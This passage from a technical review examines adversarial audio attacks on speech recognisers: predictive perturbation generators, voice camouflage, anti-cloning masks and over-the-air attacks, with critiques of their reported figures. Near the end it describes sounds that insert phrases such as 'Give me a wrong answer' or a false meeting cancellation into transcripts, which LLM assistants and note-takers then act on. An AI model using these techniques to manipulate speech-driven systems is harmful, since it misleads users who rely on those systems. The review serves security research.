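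The generator changed the predicted command for up to 43.5% of recordings, compared with 90.5% for the best offline expert. These recordings came from the classifier's training data but were new to the generator. On recordings that neither network had seen, the generator succeeded up to 42.2% of the time, so the attack did not depend on the classifier having trained on the recordings.

The 43.5% rate required bursts at full amplitude. At most amplitudes, the generator's success rate was 30% to 50% of the expert's, and it clearly outperformed random noise.

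Gong and colleagues trained one generator on expert times for bursts at a tenth of full amplitude and another on expert times for bursts at half amplitude. The choice of amplitude mattered less for the generators than for the experts. That would help an attacker playing the bursts in a room, who cannot know exactly how loud they will be when they reach the recogniser.

They also tracked the generator's estimates during 64 attacks. Before receiving any speech, the generator estimated nearly the same times for every recording. Its estimates barely changed during silence, shifted sharply when the person began to speak, and on average came closer to the expert's times as more speech arrived. In one example, the estimates did not settle until about halfway through the speech, when the generator had already emitted three of its five bursts.

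### How much of the gap comes from not knowing the future

Gong and colleagues conclude that the generator's main problem was learning to reproduce the expert's answers. The timing errors suggest that acting before the speech was complete explains little of the drop from 90.5% to 43.5%. On average, the generator emitted its bursts 0.1135 seconds away from the expert's times. When it received the whole recording before making its final estimates, the average error was still 0.1091 seconds, so acting early accounted for only about 4% of the timing error.

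An error of 0.11 seconds is eleven times the length of a burst. If the expert's five times were scattered independently and evenly over the second, always guessing their five average positions would give an error of about 0.13 seconds. The real times are probably less evenly spread, which would make a constant guess more accurate. By this measure, the generator's timing was at best moderately better than a fixed pattern.

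Timing error is an imperfect measure of success because times other than the expert's can also work. Gong and colleagues report results for random noise and for the offline expert, but not for a fixed set of five times optimised over the training recordings. The experiment therefore shows that a generator can disrupt speech while receiving it, but not that listening gives it an advantage over a universal perturbation. Reporting the success rate of bursts placed by the same network after it had received the full recording would also have helped to separate the effect of acting early from that of imperfect imitation.

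### What the simulation leaves out

The classifier chooses a single label for a one-second clip, whereas an attack on a full sentence has to keep affecting the transcript as the person continues to speak. The test also counted changing "stop" to any other command as a success, so the results don't show that a generator could make the classifier output a specific command, such as "go".

Gong and colleagues added the bursts to audio files and did not model how sound weakens and distorts as it travels through air. They describe the perturbation as audible, even at low amplitudes, but similar to the buzzing and interference people are used to hearing from loudspeakers. A real loudspeaker would also poorly reproduce a burst whose samples all have the same value, although they say an attacker could substitute any sound a loudspeaker can play.

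The lead time of 0.01 seconds was also optimistic. It covers one update of the generator, but sound takes about that long just to travel three and a half metres. Audio hardware adds delays that vary, so later researchers trained generators over random delays.

### Forecasting the input instead of the perturbation

In *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models*, Joe, Shin and Hamm instead propose a white-box attack that forecasts upcoming inputs with a recurrent network, then runs projected gradient descent on the forecast as if it were real.

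They also reimplemented the imitation attack and compared it and the forecasting attack with an offline "clairvoyant" attack that is given the true future data. On four datasets, the imitation attack reached 24% to 94% of the clairvoyant attack's success rate, and the forecasting attack reached 88% to 100%. The datasets contained images presented column by column, hospital records and motion-sensor readings, but no speech. Still, the comparison supports the view that imitation, and not just missing information, held back the first generator.

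The attack did not depend heavily on accurate forecasts. In a separate test on six datasets, Joe and colleagues replaced the forecast with inputs drawn at random from past data, and the attack kept 93% of its performance on average. They attribute this to the victim model's memory. A recurrent model carries information forward, so a perturbation now affects its later outputs, and an attack that accounts for this has an advantage even when its forecasts are poor.

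The attack is slow because it solves a new optimisation problem at every step. On driving video, it took 0.25 seconds per frame, while cameras usually deliver a frame every 0.03 seconds. The imitation attack needs only one pass through a network.

### Fast generators that still need the input

The forecasting attack also has an easier timing rule than the one for live speech, because it receives the current input before perturbing it. The attack in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin, 2020) has the same advantage. It treats the victim as a system to steer and computes each perturbation from the current input and the victim's internal state, so in the notation above $\delta_t$ depends only on $x_1, \dots, x_t$. This suits an attacker who can intercept the digital signal between the microphone and the recogniser, but not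 one with a loudspeaker, who cannot add sound to a sample that the microphone has already recorded.

In *Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2021) replaced the long optimisation with a trained generator that outputs a perturbation in one pass, up to 214 times faster than earlier audio attacks. The generator still requires the complete recording to produce a perturbation for it. They also used the generator to build universal perturbations, which do not depend on the input.

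The table shows how the requirements differ.

| Attack | Speech that $\delta_t$ can depend on | Computation once speech is available |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed perturbation | None | None |
| Predictive generator | $x_1, \dots, x_{t-d-1}$ | One network pass per update |
| Step-by-step attack | $x_1, \dots, x_t$ | A short calculation per step |
| Fast generator | $x_1, \dots, x_n$ | One network pass |
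| Per-utterance optimisation | $x_1, \dots, x_n$ | Many gradient steps |

Guesmi and colleagues consider the fast generator impractical for live use because its running time adds to the delay before the sound arrives. But even an instantaneous generator would have to wait for the last sample, $x_n$, which is too late for live speech.

Their own method, ROOM, has the same limit. It does some of an attack's computation before the attacker obtains the input, to prepare a starting point for the rest, but the rest can begin only when the complete input is available. On small colour images, ROOM reached a 60% success rate at 200 images per second, while ordinary projected gradient descent managed 1.4 images per second at the same success rate. Such methods could protect a voice message before someone sends it, but attacking a live conversation still requires a fixed sound or a prediction.

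## Simulated live attacks on continuous speech

Gong and colleagues tested prediction on one-word commands. In *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021) extended it to full sentences. They wanted a sound that would shield a conversation from any speech recogniser that might be recording it, without disturbing the people talking. The sound had to keep pace with the speaker and be hard for an eavesdropper to remove. The attack is untargeted, and the generator is trained in a white-box setting.

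### One perturbation for many possible continuations

Chiquier and colleagues trained a network to output the perturbation directly. An attacker could instead forecast the speech and then compute a perturbation for the forecast, as Joe, Shin and Hamm did with other kinds of data. This is hard with speech because half a second of audio at 16,000 samples per second has 8,000 samples, and an accurate forecast would need the right words, timing and pitch. The attacker would then have to run an optimisation before the words arrived. Chiquier and colleagues' network does not have to predict a single continuation, because the same perturbation can disrupt many of them.

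Let $x_{[a,b]}$ be the speech between $a$ and $b$ seconds. At time $s$, the generator $g_\theta$ takes a spectrogram of the last two seconds and outputs half a second of waveform, which plays after a lead time of half a second:

$$\delta_{[s+0.5,\; s+1.0]} = g_\theta\big(x_{[s-2,\; s]}\big)$$

The generator's parameters $\theta$ solve

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \text{CTC-Loss}\big(x + \delta,\; y\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

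where $y$ is the correct transcript. Training uses complete recordings, so the loss can measure the damage to speech that the generator has not received. The gradient passes back through the recogniser, whose weights stay fixed, and into the generator. The generator is a convolutional network that first compresses the spectrogram and then expands the result into a waveform.

This objective avoids the averaging problem of imitation learning, because the generator has no expert to copy. If one perturbation does the most damage on average across the likely continuations, training favours that perturbation at full strength.

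The bound $\varepsilon$ limits the largest sample value, as in Neekhara and colleagues' universal attack. Chiquier and colleagues aimed to make the sound about as loud as normal background noise. It can't be much fainter, because it has to travel as far as the voice to reach a distant microphone.

### The timeline of an utterance

The generator needs two seconds of speech before it can produce its first output, which plays half a second later.

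| Speech the generator receives | Output ready at | Speech it perturbs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.0 s | 2.014 s | 2.5 to 3.0 s |
| 0.5 to 2.5 s | 2.514 s | 3.0 to 3.5 s |
| 1.0 to 3.0 s | 3.014 s | 3.5 to 4.0 s |

One pass through the network takes 0.014 seconds, which leaves 0.486 seconds of the lead time for recording the speech, playing the perturbation and letting the sound cross the room. Gong and colleagues had allowed only 0.01 seconds for the whole process.

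The perturbation covers speech between half a second and a full second after the last sample the generator received. At 150 words per minute, that is one to three words ahead.

The first 2.5 seconds of speech are unprotected. Many voice commands would be over by then, so this method suits long conversations better than commands. A related problem occurs whenever the person resumes talking after a long pause, because the generator's input is then mostly silence, which contains little information about the next sentence.

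### Results on DeepSpeech

Chiquier and colleagues compared their method with three alternatives on DeepSpeech. The first was random noise of equal amplitude. The second was an "online" gradient attack, which optimised a perturbation for speech that had just ended and played it over the speech that followed. The third was an offline gradient attack with access to the future speech, which a live attacker would not have.

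| Sound added to the speech | WER |
|---|---|
| None | 11.3% |
| Random noise | 12.8% |
| Online gradient attack | 20.5% |
| Predictive attack | 80.2% |
| Offline gradient attack | 100.9% |

The predictive attack raised the WER by 68.9 percentage points, 77% of the offline attack's increase. For comparison, Gong and colleagues' generator succeeded less than half as often as its offline expert.

The abstract of *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* reports a 3.9-fold advantage over the online attack, which is $80.2 / 20.5$. The same calculation with character error rates gives the paper's other headline figure, 6.6. The project page lists slightly higher ratios, 4.17 and 7.27, without explaining the difference.

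These ratios compare the method with a weak alternative. The online attack fits a perturbation to one stretch of speech and plays it over another, which Lu and colleagues had already found rarely works. Beating the online attack shows that an attacker has to allow for the delay, but a fixed perturbation allows for it too.

A WER of 80.2% also means that the recogniser still transcribed about a fifth of the original words correctly, or more if it inserted extra words. Short words such as "the" were the hardest to disrupt. This may be partly because a garbled transcript is likely to contain a few common short words that match the original by chance. Such words reveal little about a conversation. A language model could use nearby correct words to fix some errors, but it should help less when most of a sentence is wrong.

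### Whether the generator uses the speech it receives

A network trained in this way could ignore its input and produce much the same sound for everyone. To test this, Chiquier and colleagues played perturbations generated from one speaker's voice over another speaker's voice. This swap lowered the WER from 80.2% to 35.0%. The clean rate was 11.3%, so the swapped perturbations added 23.7 points of error instead of 68.9. About two thirds of the attack's effect therefore depended on matching the perturbation to the speech.

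This is good evidence that the generator responds to its input, but it does not show that it predicts upcoming words. Swapping speakers changes the voice, the words and the positions of the pauses at once. A generator that adapted only to a person's pitch and accent would also do worse after a swap. Exchanging perturbations between two sentences from the same speaker would distinguish between these explanations.

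The attack also became less effective as the delay increased. This is expected if recent speech helps the generator, because older speech contains less information about what comes next.

### The missing comparison with a fixed perturbation

Chiquier and colleagues did not include a universal perturbation among their baselines. This is the most important comparison for a predictive attack, because a universal perturbation is a fixed sound that also works on live speech and could cover the first 2.5 seconds.

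The swap test gives a rough lower bound on how well a fixed perturbation would have done. A swapped perturbation does not depend on the speech it plays over, so it is in effect a fixed sound, though not one optimised for that use. If the swapped pairs were representative, at least one of these sounds must reach the 35.0% average when played over everybody's speech. The best fixed perturbation at this loudness would therefore reach a WER of at least about 35%, and the predictive attack's WER would be at most about 2.3 times as high ($80.2/35.0$).

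The real advantage could be much smaller. Two years earlier, Neekhara and colleagues disrupted Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech with fixed perturbations. They used different recordings and loudness limits, so the results are not directly comparable, but their results show that this family of recognisers is vulnerable to fixed sounds.

### Whether an eavesdropper could subtract the sound

Chiquier and colleagues avoid a fixed perturbation because an eavesdropper could learn and subtract it. *VSMask* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on protecting voices from cloning, makes the same argument about a repeating sound, which an eavesdropper can isolate by recording while nobody is speaking.

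Subtraction requires precise alignment. If the eavesdropper's copy is late by $\Delta$ seconds, then for a tone of frequency $f$ the part that remains has a relative amplitude of

$$2\,|\sin(\pi f \Delta)|$$

If the subtracted copy is misaligned by one sample at 16,000 samples per second, 39% of a 1,000 Hz tone's amplitude remains. At 4,000 Hz, 141% remains, so the subtraction makes the tone louder. But an eavesdropper with a recording can try many alignments and keep the best one. If the loudspeaker and microphone stay in place, a copy recorded during a pause in speech also includes the room's echoes. The argument is therefore sound in principle.

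However, it applies to predictive perturbations too if the eavesdropper has a copy of the generator. The first 2.5 seconds of speech are clean, so the eavesdropper can feed the first two seconds into the generator, compute the first perturbation and subtract it from the recording $r$:

$$x_{[2.5,\,3.0]} = r_{[2.5,\,3.0]} - g_\theta\big(x_{[0,\,2]}\big)$$

This recovers the next half-second of clean speech, which the eavesdropper can use to compute a later perturbation, repeating the process until the speech ends. In a room, small errors would accumulate because the eavesdropper's microphone does not record exactly what the generator received. Wang and colleagues concede that an attacker with full knowledge of their system could reverse engineer it to recover the original audio.

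Both methods therefore depend on a secret. An eavesdropper can record a fixed sound whenever the speaker pauses, while a generator's weights are harder to obtain. A user could reduce this difference by switching between many fixed sounds. The risk of subtraction is a reason to prefer a predictive attack, but the fixed-sound baseline is still needed to determine how much of the 80.2% comes from processing the speech.

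### A later comparison on wav2vec 2.0

In 2026, Xie, Cullen and colleagues compared attacks on the CTC recogniser wav2vec 2.0. They reimplemented the camouflage generator and optimised a fixed perturbation for the same recogniser. They also built a new generator, Semantic Gambit, which combines the audio with the recogniser's transcript of the speech so far and a prediction of up to 15 tokens of what comes next, made by the language model Llama 3 8B.

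Each attack perturbed one three-second window, with 20 dB less power than the speech in that window. The researchers varied how much speech came before the window (one to four seconds) and the delay between the end of that speech and the start of the perturbation. The table shows the WER averaged over the four lengths of earlier speech. The clean WER was about 2%.

| Attack | No delay | 0.5 s delay | 1.0 s delay |
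|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage generator, reimplemented | 6.1% | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| Fixed perturbation | 13.8% | 13.9% | 12.2% |
| New generator, sound only | 15.6% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| New generator, sound and text | 27.9% | 19.2% | 17.0% |

The fixed perturbation beat the reimplemented camouflage generator in all 12 combinations of speech length and delay, but it might not have done so in the original experiment. The original generator produced half a second at a time and updated its output as speech arrived, whereas the reimplementation had to produce three seconds at once. With a half-second delay, the reimplementation's output ended 3.5 seconds after the last speech it had received, compared with one second in the original design. The recogniser and the loudness rule also differed.

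Using sound alone, the new generator did better than the fixed perturbation, but only by two to three points on average. When the delay increased from zero to one second, the generator lost 1.4 points and the fixed perturbation lost 1.5. If recent sound were very useful, the generator should have lost considerably more.

### How much a forecast of the words adds

Xie and colleagues report a main result of 35.6% WER with sound and text, after one second of speech and with no delay. The perturbation lasts only three seconds, so this figure is not comparable with the 80.2% on DeepSpeech. The median WER in this setting was 93.3% on utterances of 6 to 15 words and 27.2% on longer ones.

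A live attacker could not achieve the zero-delay results with this system. On a data-centre graphics card, the full computation took 0.66 seconds on average and never less than 0.56 seconds, and the language model took up almost all of that time. Of the delays tested, only one second is long enough for the computation to finish. At that delay, the generator with text averaged 17.0%, compared with 12.2% for the fixed perturbation.

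The sound-only generator needs only a few milliseconds, so a live attacker could use it with a half-second delay. At that delay it averaged 17.1%, about the same as the generator with text averaged at a one-second delay. On this hardware, the time spent on the forecast cancels out its benefit, though a faster language model could change that.

It is also unclear whether the forecast itself helps. Xie and colleagues trained a version that received the recogniser's transcript of the upcoming words instead of the language model's guess. With no delay, this version averaged 17.9%, well below the 27.9% with guessed words. With a one-second delay, it did slightly better than the version with guessed words, at 18.1%. Knowing the words in advance was therefore not a consistent advantage. The sound-only version lacked both the forecast and the transcript of earlier speech, so comparing against it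 can't separate their effects. Testing a generator that received the earlier transcript but no forecast would have separated them.

Differences of a few points may also be due to chance, because each result comes from one training run and similar designs gave quite different results. With three seconds of earlier speech and a one-second delay, four versions of the generator with text ranged from 11.3% to 21.5%. The loudness calculation used the power of the upcoming speech, which a live attacker would have to estimate. This is a minor concern, since Xie and colleagues found that an estimate from earlier speech would typically be wrong by only 1.3 dB.

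### The same idea against voice cloning

VSMask applies prediction to a different task. Voice-cloning systems use a speaker encoder, a network that turns a recording into a vector describing the speaker's voice. Wang and colleagues generate perturbations that move this vector towards a different person's voice, so that a clone made from the recording sounds like someone else. With $E$ for the encoder, $x$ for the protected speech and $y$ for a recording of the other person, the generator minimises

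$$\big\|E(x+\delta) - E(y)\big\|^2 - \lambda\,\big\|E(x+\delta) - E(x)\big\|^2$$

up to a constant scale. The first term pulls the vector towards the chosen voice, and the second pushes it away from the real one. The second term alone was not enough. When Wang and colleagues left out the chosen voice, the clones became noisy but still sounded like the original speaker.

The generator resembles the camouflage network but works with shorter audio segments. It receives 1.25 seconds of speech, waits 0.4 seconds, and produces a perturbation for the next 0.4 seconds. One pass takes about 13 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and converting between sound and spectrogram takes about 200 milliseconds more, so both steps finish within the 0.4-second wait. Each user needs a separate generator, which takes up to five minutes to train.

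VSMask also protects the start of the speech by applying a fixed perturbation for the first 1.65 seconds, after which the generator takes over. Without this, an attacker could cut out the unprotected opening and clone the voice from that alone. The combination is close to the ideal predictive attack of the previous section, which plays a prepared sound until it can respond to the speech.

Wang and colleagues used the cloning system AdaIN-VC to make 100 clones of each of 60 speakers, and counted how many passed as the real speaker in an automatic voice check. They also repeated the fixed opening sound throughout the speech, a comparison that the camouflage study lacked. The ranges cover different combinations of male and female voices.

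| Protection | Clones that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 86.0% to 93.2% |
| Random noise | 81.5% to 89.0% |
| Repeated fixed perturbation | 8.6% to 12.5% |
| VSMask | 0% |
| Offline optimisation, 1,500 steps | 0% |

The repeated fixed sound stopped 87% to 90% of the clones that would otherwise have passed, and the predictive system also stopped the rest. The fixed sound had a slightly higher amplitude limit than VSMask, 0.12 compared with about 0.10. Prediction therefore gave a modest improvement, most of which a user might not notice unless an attacker made many attempts.

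The result is limited evidence about predicting words. VSMask has to hide the speaker's voice, which changes much less during a sentence than the words do, so earlier speech is a good guide to it. Training for one known speaker makes the task easier still. *Adversarial Perturbation Prediction for Real-Time Protection of Speech Privacy* (2024) also benefits from the voice's stability. Its generator starts from a perturbation computed for speech already received and refines it for the speech that follows. It reduced the average accuracy of several speaker-recognition methods by 89%, also without having to anticipate any words.

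### Live protection without prediction

Several newer systems handle live speech without forecasting perturbations. AudioShield, which Jin and colleagues designed for online calls, sits between the microphone and the calling software. It encodes the speech, adds a fixed perturbation to the encoded version and decodes the result. This delays the voice by about 409 milliseconds, but the perturbation cannot arrive too late because the system holds the speech until the perturbation has been added. The approach works only when the user controls the signal before anyone else receives it, so it cannot protect a person whose voice reaches an eavesdropper's microphone directly.

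Work on cloning has moved in a similar direction. LiveMask, the real-time mode of *ClearMask* (2025), applies a general frequency filter and a universal reverberation with milliseconds of delay. *SafeSpeech* (2025) still computes perturbations from a person's speech and plays them continuously, but needs about 14 seconds of preparation, compared with about 300 for VSMask.

### Prediction with a chosen transcript

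As of December 2026, Semantic Gambit appears to be the only predictive attack on continuous speech transcription from 2025 or 2026, and it is untargeted. No published predictive attack appears to force a chosen transcript. VSMask has a chosen outcome, but it is a voice rather than a transcript.

Attacks that control the transcript of live speech have instead used fixed sounds. Liu and colleagues compare their GhostPrefix attack with nine earlier ones, and all four attacks they class as suitable for streaming speech use a fixed sound. Fixed sounds already succeed most of the time at replacing everything the speaker says with a short phrase, so a generator would add little for that goal.

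Prediction would be more useful for changes that depend on the speaker's words, such as removing "not" from a sentence. The generator would have to forecast whether and when the word was coming, since a perturbation a fraction of a second early or late would damage a neighbouring word. Given the camouflage network's lead time, it would need to make this forecast at least half a second in advance. The untargeted objective avoids this difficulty by rewarding any damage anywhere in the transcript.

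## Playback experiments in rooms and cars

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers added the perturbation to an audio file. An attacker targeting live speech has to play the perturbation through a loudspeaker, which changes the sound before it reaches the recogniser's microphone. None of Carlini and Wagner's perturbations worked when played this way. Later researchers did much better by simulating the distortions during training, but much of this work was on classifiers that pick one label from a short list instead of transcribing speech.

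### What happens between loudspeaker and microphone

Suppose a person says $x$ while a loudspeaker elsewhere in the room plays a perturbation $\delta$. The microphone records roughly

$$r = h_x * x + h_\delta * B\big(\mathrm{shift}(\delta, \tau)\big) + w$$

Here $w$ is background noise, and $\tau$ is the unknown delay between the start of the speech and the start of the perturbation. The filter $B$ removes frequencies that the loudspeaker and microphone handle badly. The terms $h_x$ and $h_\delta$ are room impulse responses, one for each path to the microphone.

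A room impulse response is what a microphone records after a single very short click: the click itself, then a trail of echoes from the walls and furniture. Every sample of a longer sound leaves the same trail, scaled by the sample's value. Convolution, written $*$, adds up these trails:

$$(h * \delta)_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} h_k\, \delta_{t-k}$$

Even one echo can greatly distort the sound. Suppose a reflection travels 1.7 metres further than the direct sound and arrives about 5 milliseconds later, at half the amplitude. At 200 Hz, this delay is one full cycle, so the echo reinforces the direct sound and raises its amplitude to 1.5 times the original. At 100 or 300 Hz, the echo is half a cycle out of step and lowers the amplitude to 0.5 times the original. The echo therefore changes the balance between neighbouring frequencies by a factor of three, and moving the loudspeaker changes it again.

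The usual remedy is to train over random distortions, a technique called expectation over transformation. At each step, the program distorts the current perturbation with a randomly chosen impulse response, computes the gradient for the distorted version, and updates the original. Over many steps, features that help in only one room tend to cancel out, while those that help in most rooms remain. Yakura and Sakuma applied this to speech in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), using impulse responses recorded in various places.

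A simulator can also calculate an impulse response from the room's dimensions, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and the reverberation time, as in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019). In *Imperio* (2019), perturbations trained on many simulated rooms were more robust than those based on real measurements, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know the room.

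These attacks targeted known recordings. Li, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *AdvPulse* (2020) that earlier over-the-air attackers mixed the perturbation with the speech and played both from one loudspeaker. This fixes the alignment in advance, which is impossible when a person is speaking live.

### A half-second sound trained over random delays

AdvPulse is an additive sound lasting half a second. To make it work at any point in the speech, Li and colleagues included the delay among the random distortions:

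$$\min_\delta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau,h,w}\Big[L\big(f(x + h * B(\mathrm{shift}(\delta,\tau)) + w),\, y_t\big) + \alpha\|\delta\|_2 + \gamma\,\mathrm{dist}(\delta, \hat\delta)\Big]$$

The attacker chooses the label $y_t$. The last two terms keep the sound quiet and similar to $\hat\delta$, a recording of birdsong. The delay $\tau$ is drawn uniformly from the values that keep the whole sound inside the clip. Li and colleagues drew the other distortions from 218 measured impulse responses and 92 recordings of background noise.

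The experiments attacked two classifiers, one that identified which of ten known people was speaking and one that recognised ten one-word commands, such as "stop" and "go". Both make a single decision about the whole clip, so they are much easier to attack with a brief sound than a recogniser that transcribes every word.

The sounds were also less universal than the term suggests. Li and colleagues trained a separate sound for each pair of true and target labels, 90 per classifier, using only utterances with that true label. The sound that turns "stop" into "go" worked on new recordings of "stop", but they do not report testing it on other commands. An attacker would therefore need to know who was going to speak or which command they would give. Knowing the speaker may be realistic, but a universal perturbation is much less useful if the attacker has to know the command in advance.

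When Li and colleagues added the sounds digitally, with delays in steps of a millisecond, the success rate was 96.9% for speakers and 96.8% for commands. They then played the sounds in an office, an apartment and a car.

| Setting | Speaker recognition | Command recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Office, first arrangement | 82.7% | 91.1% |
| Office, second arrangement | 92.4% | 92.0% |
| Apartment | 92.9% | 86.7% |
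| Car, engine off | 96% | 100% |
| Car, idling | 96% | 98% |
| Car, moving at 30–40 mph | 74% | 78% |

The indoor average was 89.6%, with the attacking loudspeaker 2.6 to 2.7 metres from the microphone. The average over all three car conditions was 90.3%. The 76.0% given for vehicles in the abstract is the average for the moving car only. Each indoor figure comes from 225 trials and each car figure from 50. In all trials, a second loudspeaker played recordings of the victim's speech.

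Li and colleagues also tested the command classifier on four people speaking live into a phone. The attack failed in only 3 of 240 trials, which is better than with recordings, probably because the sound came from a nearby laptop or from a loudspeaker one metre away. In a separate test with one of these people, the success rate fell from 100% at 1.5 metres to 68% at 4.5 metres and 62% at 5 metres.

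Li and colleagues tested the attack on full transcription only as a proof of concept, using DeepSpeech. A short sound over the word "kitchen" made the recogniser transcribe "kitchen lights off" as "unlock the door". The effect usually faded after two or three words, and a longer command needed two sounds. They give examples but no success rate for this test, so the 89.6% figure does not show how well the attack works on full transcription.

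*SUAD* (2025) also uses random-delay training, but for defense. A phone's own loudspeaker plays an inaudible perturbation to block hidden ultrasonic commands, which could arrive at any moment.

### A repeating sound that is always on

An attacker can also play the perturbation continuously, so that it doesn't need to be timed. Gong, Ramos and colleagues did this in *AudiDoS* (2019), before AdvPulse. During training, they rotated the perturbation by random amounts, moving samples from one end to the other, so that it would not depend on a particular alignment. In a real-world test on a spoken-keyword classifier, it produced a 78% error rate. Random noise of the same magnitude produced 48%, so the optimisation accounted for well under half of the errors.

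Fakih, Kanj and colleagues (2023), in *AudioFool*, tried to build insensitivity to timing into the sound itself. They searched over spectra in which every frequency has zero phase, converted each spectrum into a short waveform, and repeated the waveform to fill the clip. If one cycle lasts $P$ samples, then

$$\mathrm{shift}(\delta,\, \tau + P) = \mathrm{shift}(\delta,\, \tau)$$

Only the position within a cycle can matter. Fakih and colleagues chose the cycle to tolerate shifts of up to 30 milliseconds, roughly the time sound takes to travel ten metres, but they do not state the cycle's length. If it were 30 milliseconds, their sampling rate of 8,000 samples per second would leave 240 possible alignments, whereas AdvPulse had to work at about 8,000 starting points in a one-second command.

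The result is less sensitive to timing, but not completely insensitive. At a frequency $f$, let $X$ and $V$ be the strengths of the speech and the perturbation, and let $\varphi$ be their phase difference with no delay. The energy of the mixture is

$$X^2 + V^2 + 2XV\cos(\varphi - 2\pi f\tau)$$

A delay changes the third term but not the first two. Setting the phases to zero cannot prevent this, because a delay changes them again. Zeroing the phases does roughly halve the number of values to search, which may help explain why the method found a good perturbation in its first iteration, while an ordinary waveform search usually needed at least five.

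Fakih and colleagues attacked two classifiers with 36 labels (35 words and a noise class) and counted any wrong label as a success. Restricting the universal perturbation to a repeating sound raised the success rate from 73% to 95.7% on a classifier that takes the raw waveform, but lowered it from 74% to 53% on one that first converts the audio into frequency bands.

To test timing, the researchers shifted 100 perturbations of each type cyclically, so that samples pushed off one end of the clip came back at the other. This corresponds to a sound that is already playing when the person begins to speak and continues until they finish. The repeating perturbations held up better on average.

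The evidence from real rooms is harder to interpret. Fakih and colleagues played and re-recorded the test set in a quiet suburban home and a busy university space, then fine-tuned the classifiers on the unperturbed recordings to restore their accuracy. In the over-the-air condition, the repeating sound outperformed an ordinary perturbation by up to 12.7 percentage points. However, they use "over the air" for the fine-tuned classifiers, so it is unclear whether the perturbations in this comparison were also played through a loudspeaker.

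To solve the timing problem, Li and colleagues trained a brief sound to tolerate many delays in AdvPulse, while Fakih and colleagues allowed only sounds for which most delays are equivalent in AudioFool. AudioFool lets the attacker start the sound at any time, but the sound plays continuously. The method also seems unsuitable for making the recognizer output a chosen sentence, because a short repeating cycle has nearly the same spectrum in every frame, whereas a sentence is a sequence of different sounds.

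### GhostPrefix through a loudspeaker

Liu and colleagues tested two of the three GhostPrefix attacks over the air, one that inserts a phrase before the speaker's words and one that replaces the whole transcript. They retrained the sounds with added noise, random limits on the frequency range, and 271 measured impulse responses. They also put up to two seconds of silence before each sound and up to two seconds after it, because an attacker cannot know exactly when the recording or the speech will start.

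The tests covered Whisper-base, the turbo version of Whisper Large v3, and an Omnilingual model with 300 million parameters. All three recognisers produce text token by token, so the results do not cover CTC models. The table shows the success rates, with dashes for combinations that Liu and colleagues do not report.

| Setting and average noise | Phrase: Whisper-base | Phrase: Whisper turbo | Phrase: Omnilingual | Replacement: Whisper-base | Replacement: Omnilingual |
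|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, 42 dB | 92% | 91% | 95% | 90% | 96.7% |
| Apartment, 60 dB | 90% | 84% | 92% | 85% | 91.7% |
| Car, engine off, 46 dB | 97% | – | 100% | – | 96.7% |
| Car, idling, 50 dB | 100% | – | 96.7% | – | 93.3% |
| Car, moving at 40–50 mph, 66 dB | 83.3% | – | 76.7% | – | 73.3% |

Liu and colleagues report averages of 91.5% for an inserted phrase and 89.5% for a replaced transcript. Both are unweighted averages over all entries in the table, which include rooms and cars. In the moving car alone, the averages were 80.0% and 73.3%.

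The experiment used very little speech. Indoors, the team played each sound ten times with each of two test recordings, and in the car they used only one. The 73.3% success rate in the moving car comes from 22 successes in 30 trials. Even if the trials were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 56% and 86%. They were not independent, because the team repeated three sounds over the same sentence.

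The recordings may also have been unusually easy to transcribe. After an inserted phrase, the rest of Whisper-base's transcript had a WER of 0.4% to 2.3% over the air, compared with 12.7% in the digital tests on a full test set, even though playback should make transcription harder. The retraining may have made the sounds less disruptive to the words that followed, but the choice of one or two clear sentences could also explain the difference.

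The loudspeaker was also close to the microphone. Indoors, it was 20 centimetres from the victim's laptop when the attack inserted a phrase and 10 centimetres when it replaced the transcript. At the 2.7 metres used for AdvPulse, the direct sound from the same loudspeaker at the same volume would be 23 to 29 dB weaker. Close placement also reduces much of the effect of echoes, because direct sound weakens with distance while echoes stay at a similar level throughout a small room. The success rates therefore apply to a loudspeaker on the victim's desk, not one across the room.

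Liu and colleagues call their results a lower bound, because an attacker could train the sounds on echoes and noise from a particular location. Training on road noise could well help in a moving car. The *Imperio* result gives less reason to expect that matching a room's echoes would help, and any gain might be smaller than the loss from moving the loudspeaker farther away.

Earlier work provides evidence that an attack on a full recogniser can work at a distance. In *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe VRIFLE, an attack that uses ultrasound, which a microphone's imperfections convert into a signal that the recogniser can process. They report a range of up to 10 metres while the user is speaking. A single perturbation muted up to 27,531 unseen utterances, and another altered 18,956. Liu and colleagues leave VRIFLE out of their comparison with earlier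 work. It cannot directly replace a sound from an ordinary loudspeaker, because the ultrasonic path needs its own model of distortion and the longest range requires dedicated equipment.

### Five live speakers and two applications

The most realistic GhostPrefix test used five people aged 23 to 26, including native and non-native English speakers. Each spoke freely to a laptop running Whisper-base, with 50 trials for inserted phrases and 50 for replaced transcripts. Liu and colleagues report consistently high success in both tasks for all five speakers. This supports the claim that the sounds work on unfamiliar voices and unscripted speech, at least on one small recogniser.

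The attacker still had to time the sound, playing it through a loudspeaker when the person started to speak or during a natural pause. In the digital tests on Whisper-base, the sound lasted one second for an inserted phrase and two for a replacement, and many pauses in conversation are shorter than that. Some of the sounds probably overlapped with speech, although the training described by Liu and colleagues always placed the sound before the speech. They do not report results separately by position or amount of overlap, so it is unclear how late the sound can start and still work.

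"Universal and real-time predictive adversarial perturbations for speech recognition" also tests inserted phrases on two applications that pass Whisper's transcript to a language model. A voice assistant received "Give me a wrong answer" before a question about the capital of the United States, and replied that it was Albuquerque. In the other test, the sound inserted "Next week's meeting is cancelled" near the end of a recorded meeting, and a note-taking program included the false cancellation in its summary. These are single demonstrations, but they show that an inserted sentence can affect how a program handles what people actually said.

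### The camouflage recordings

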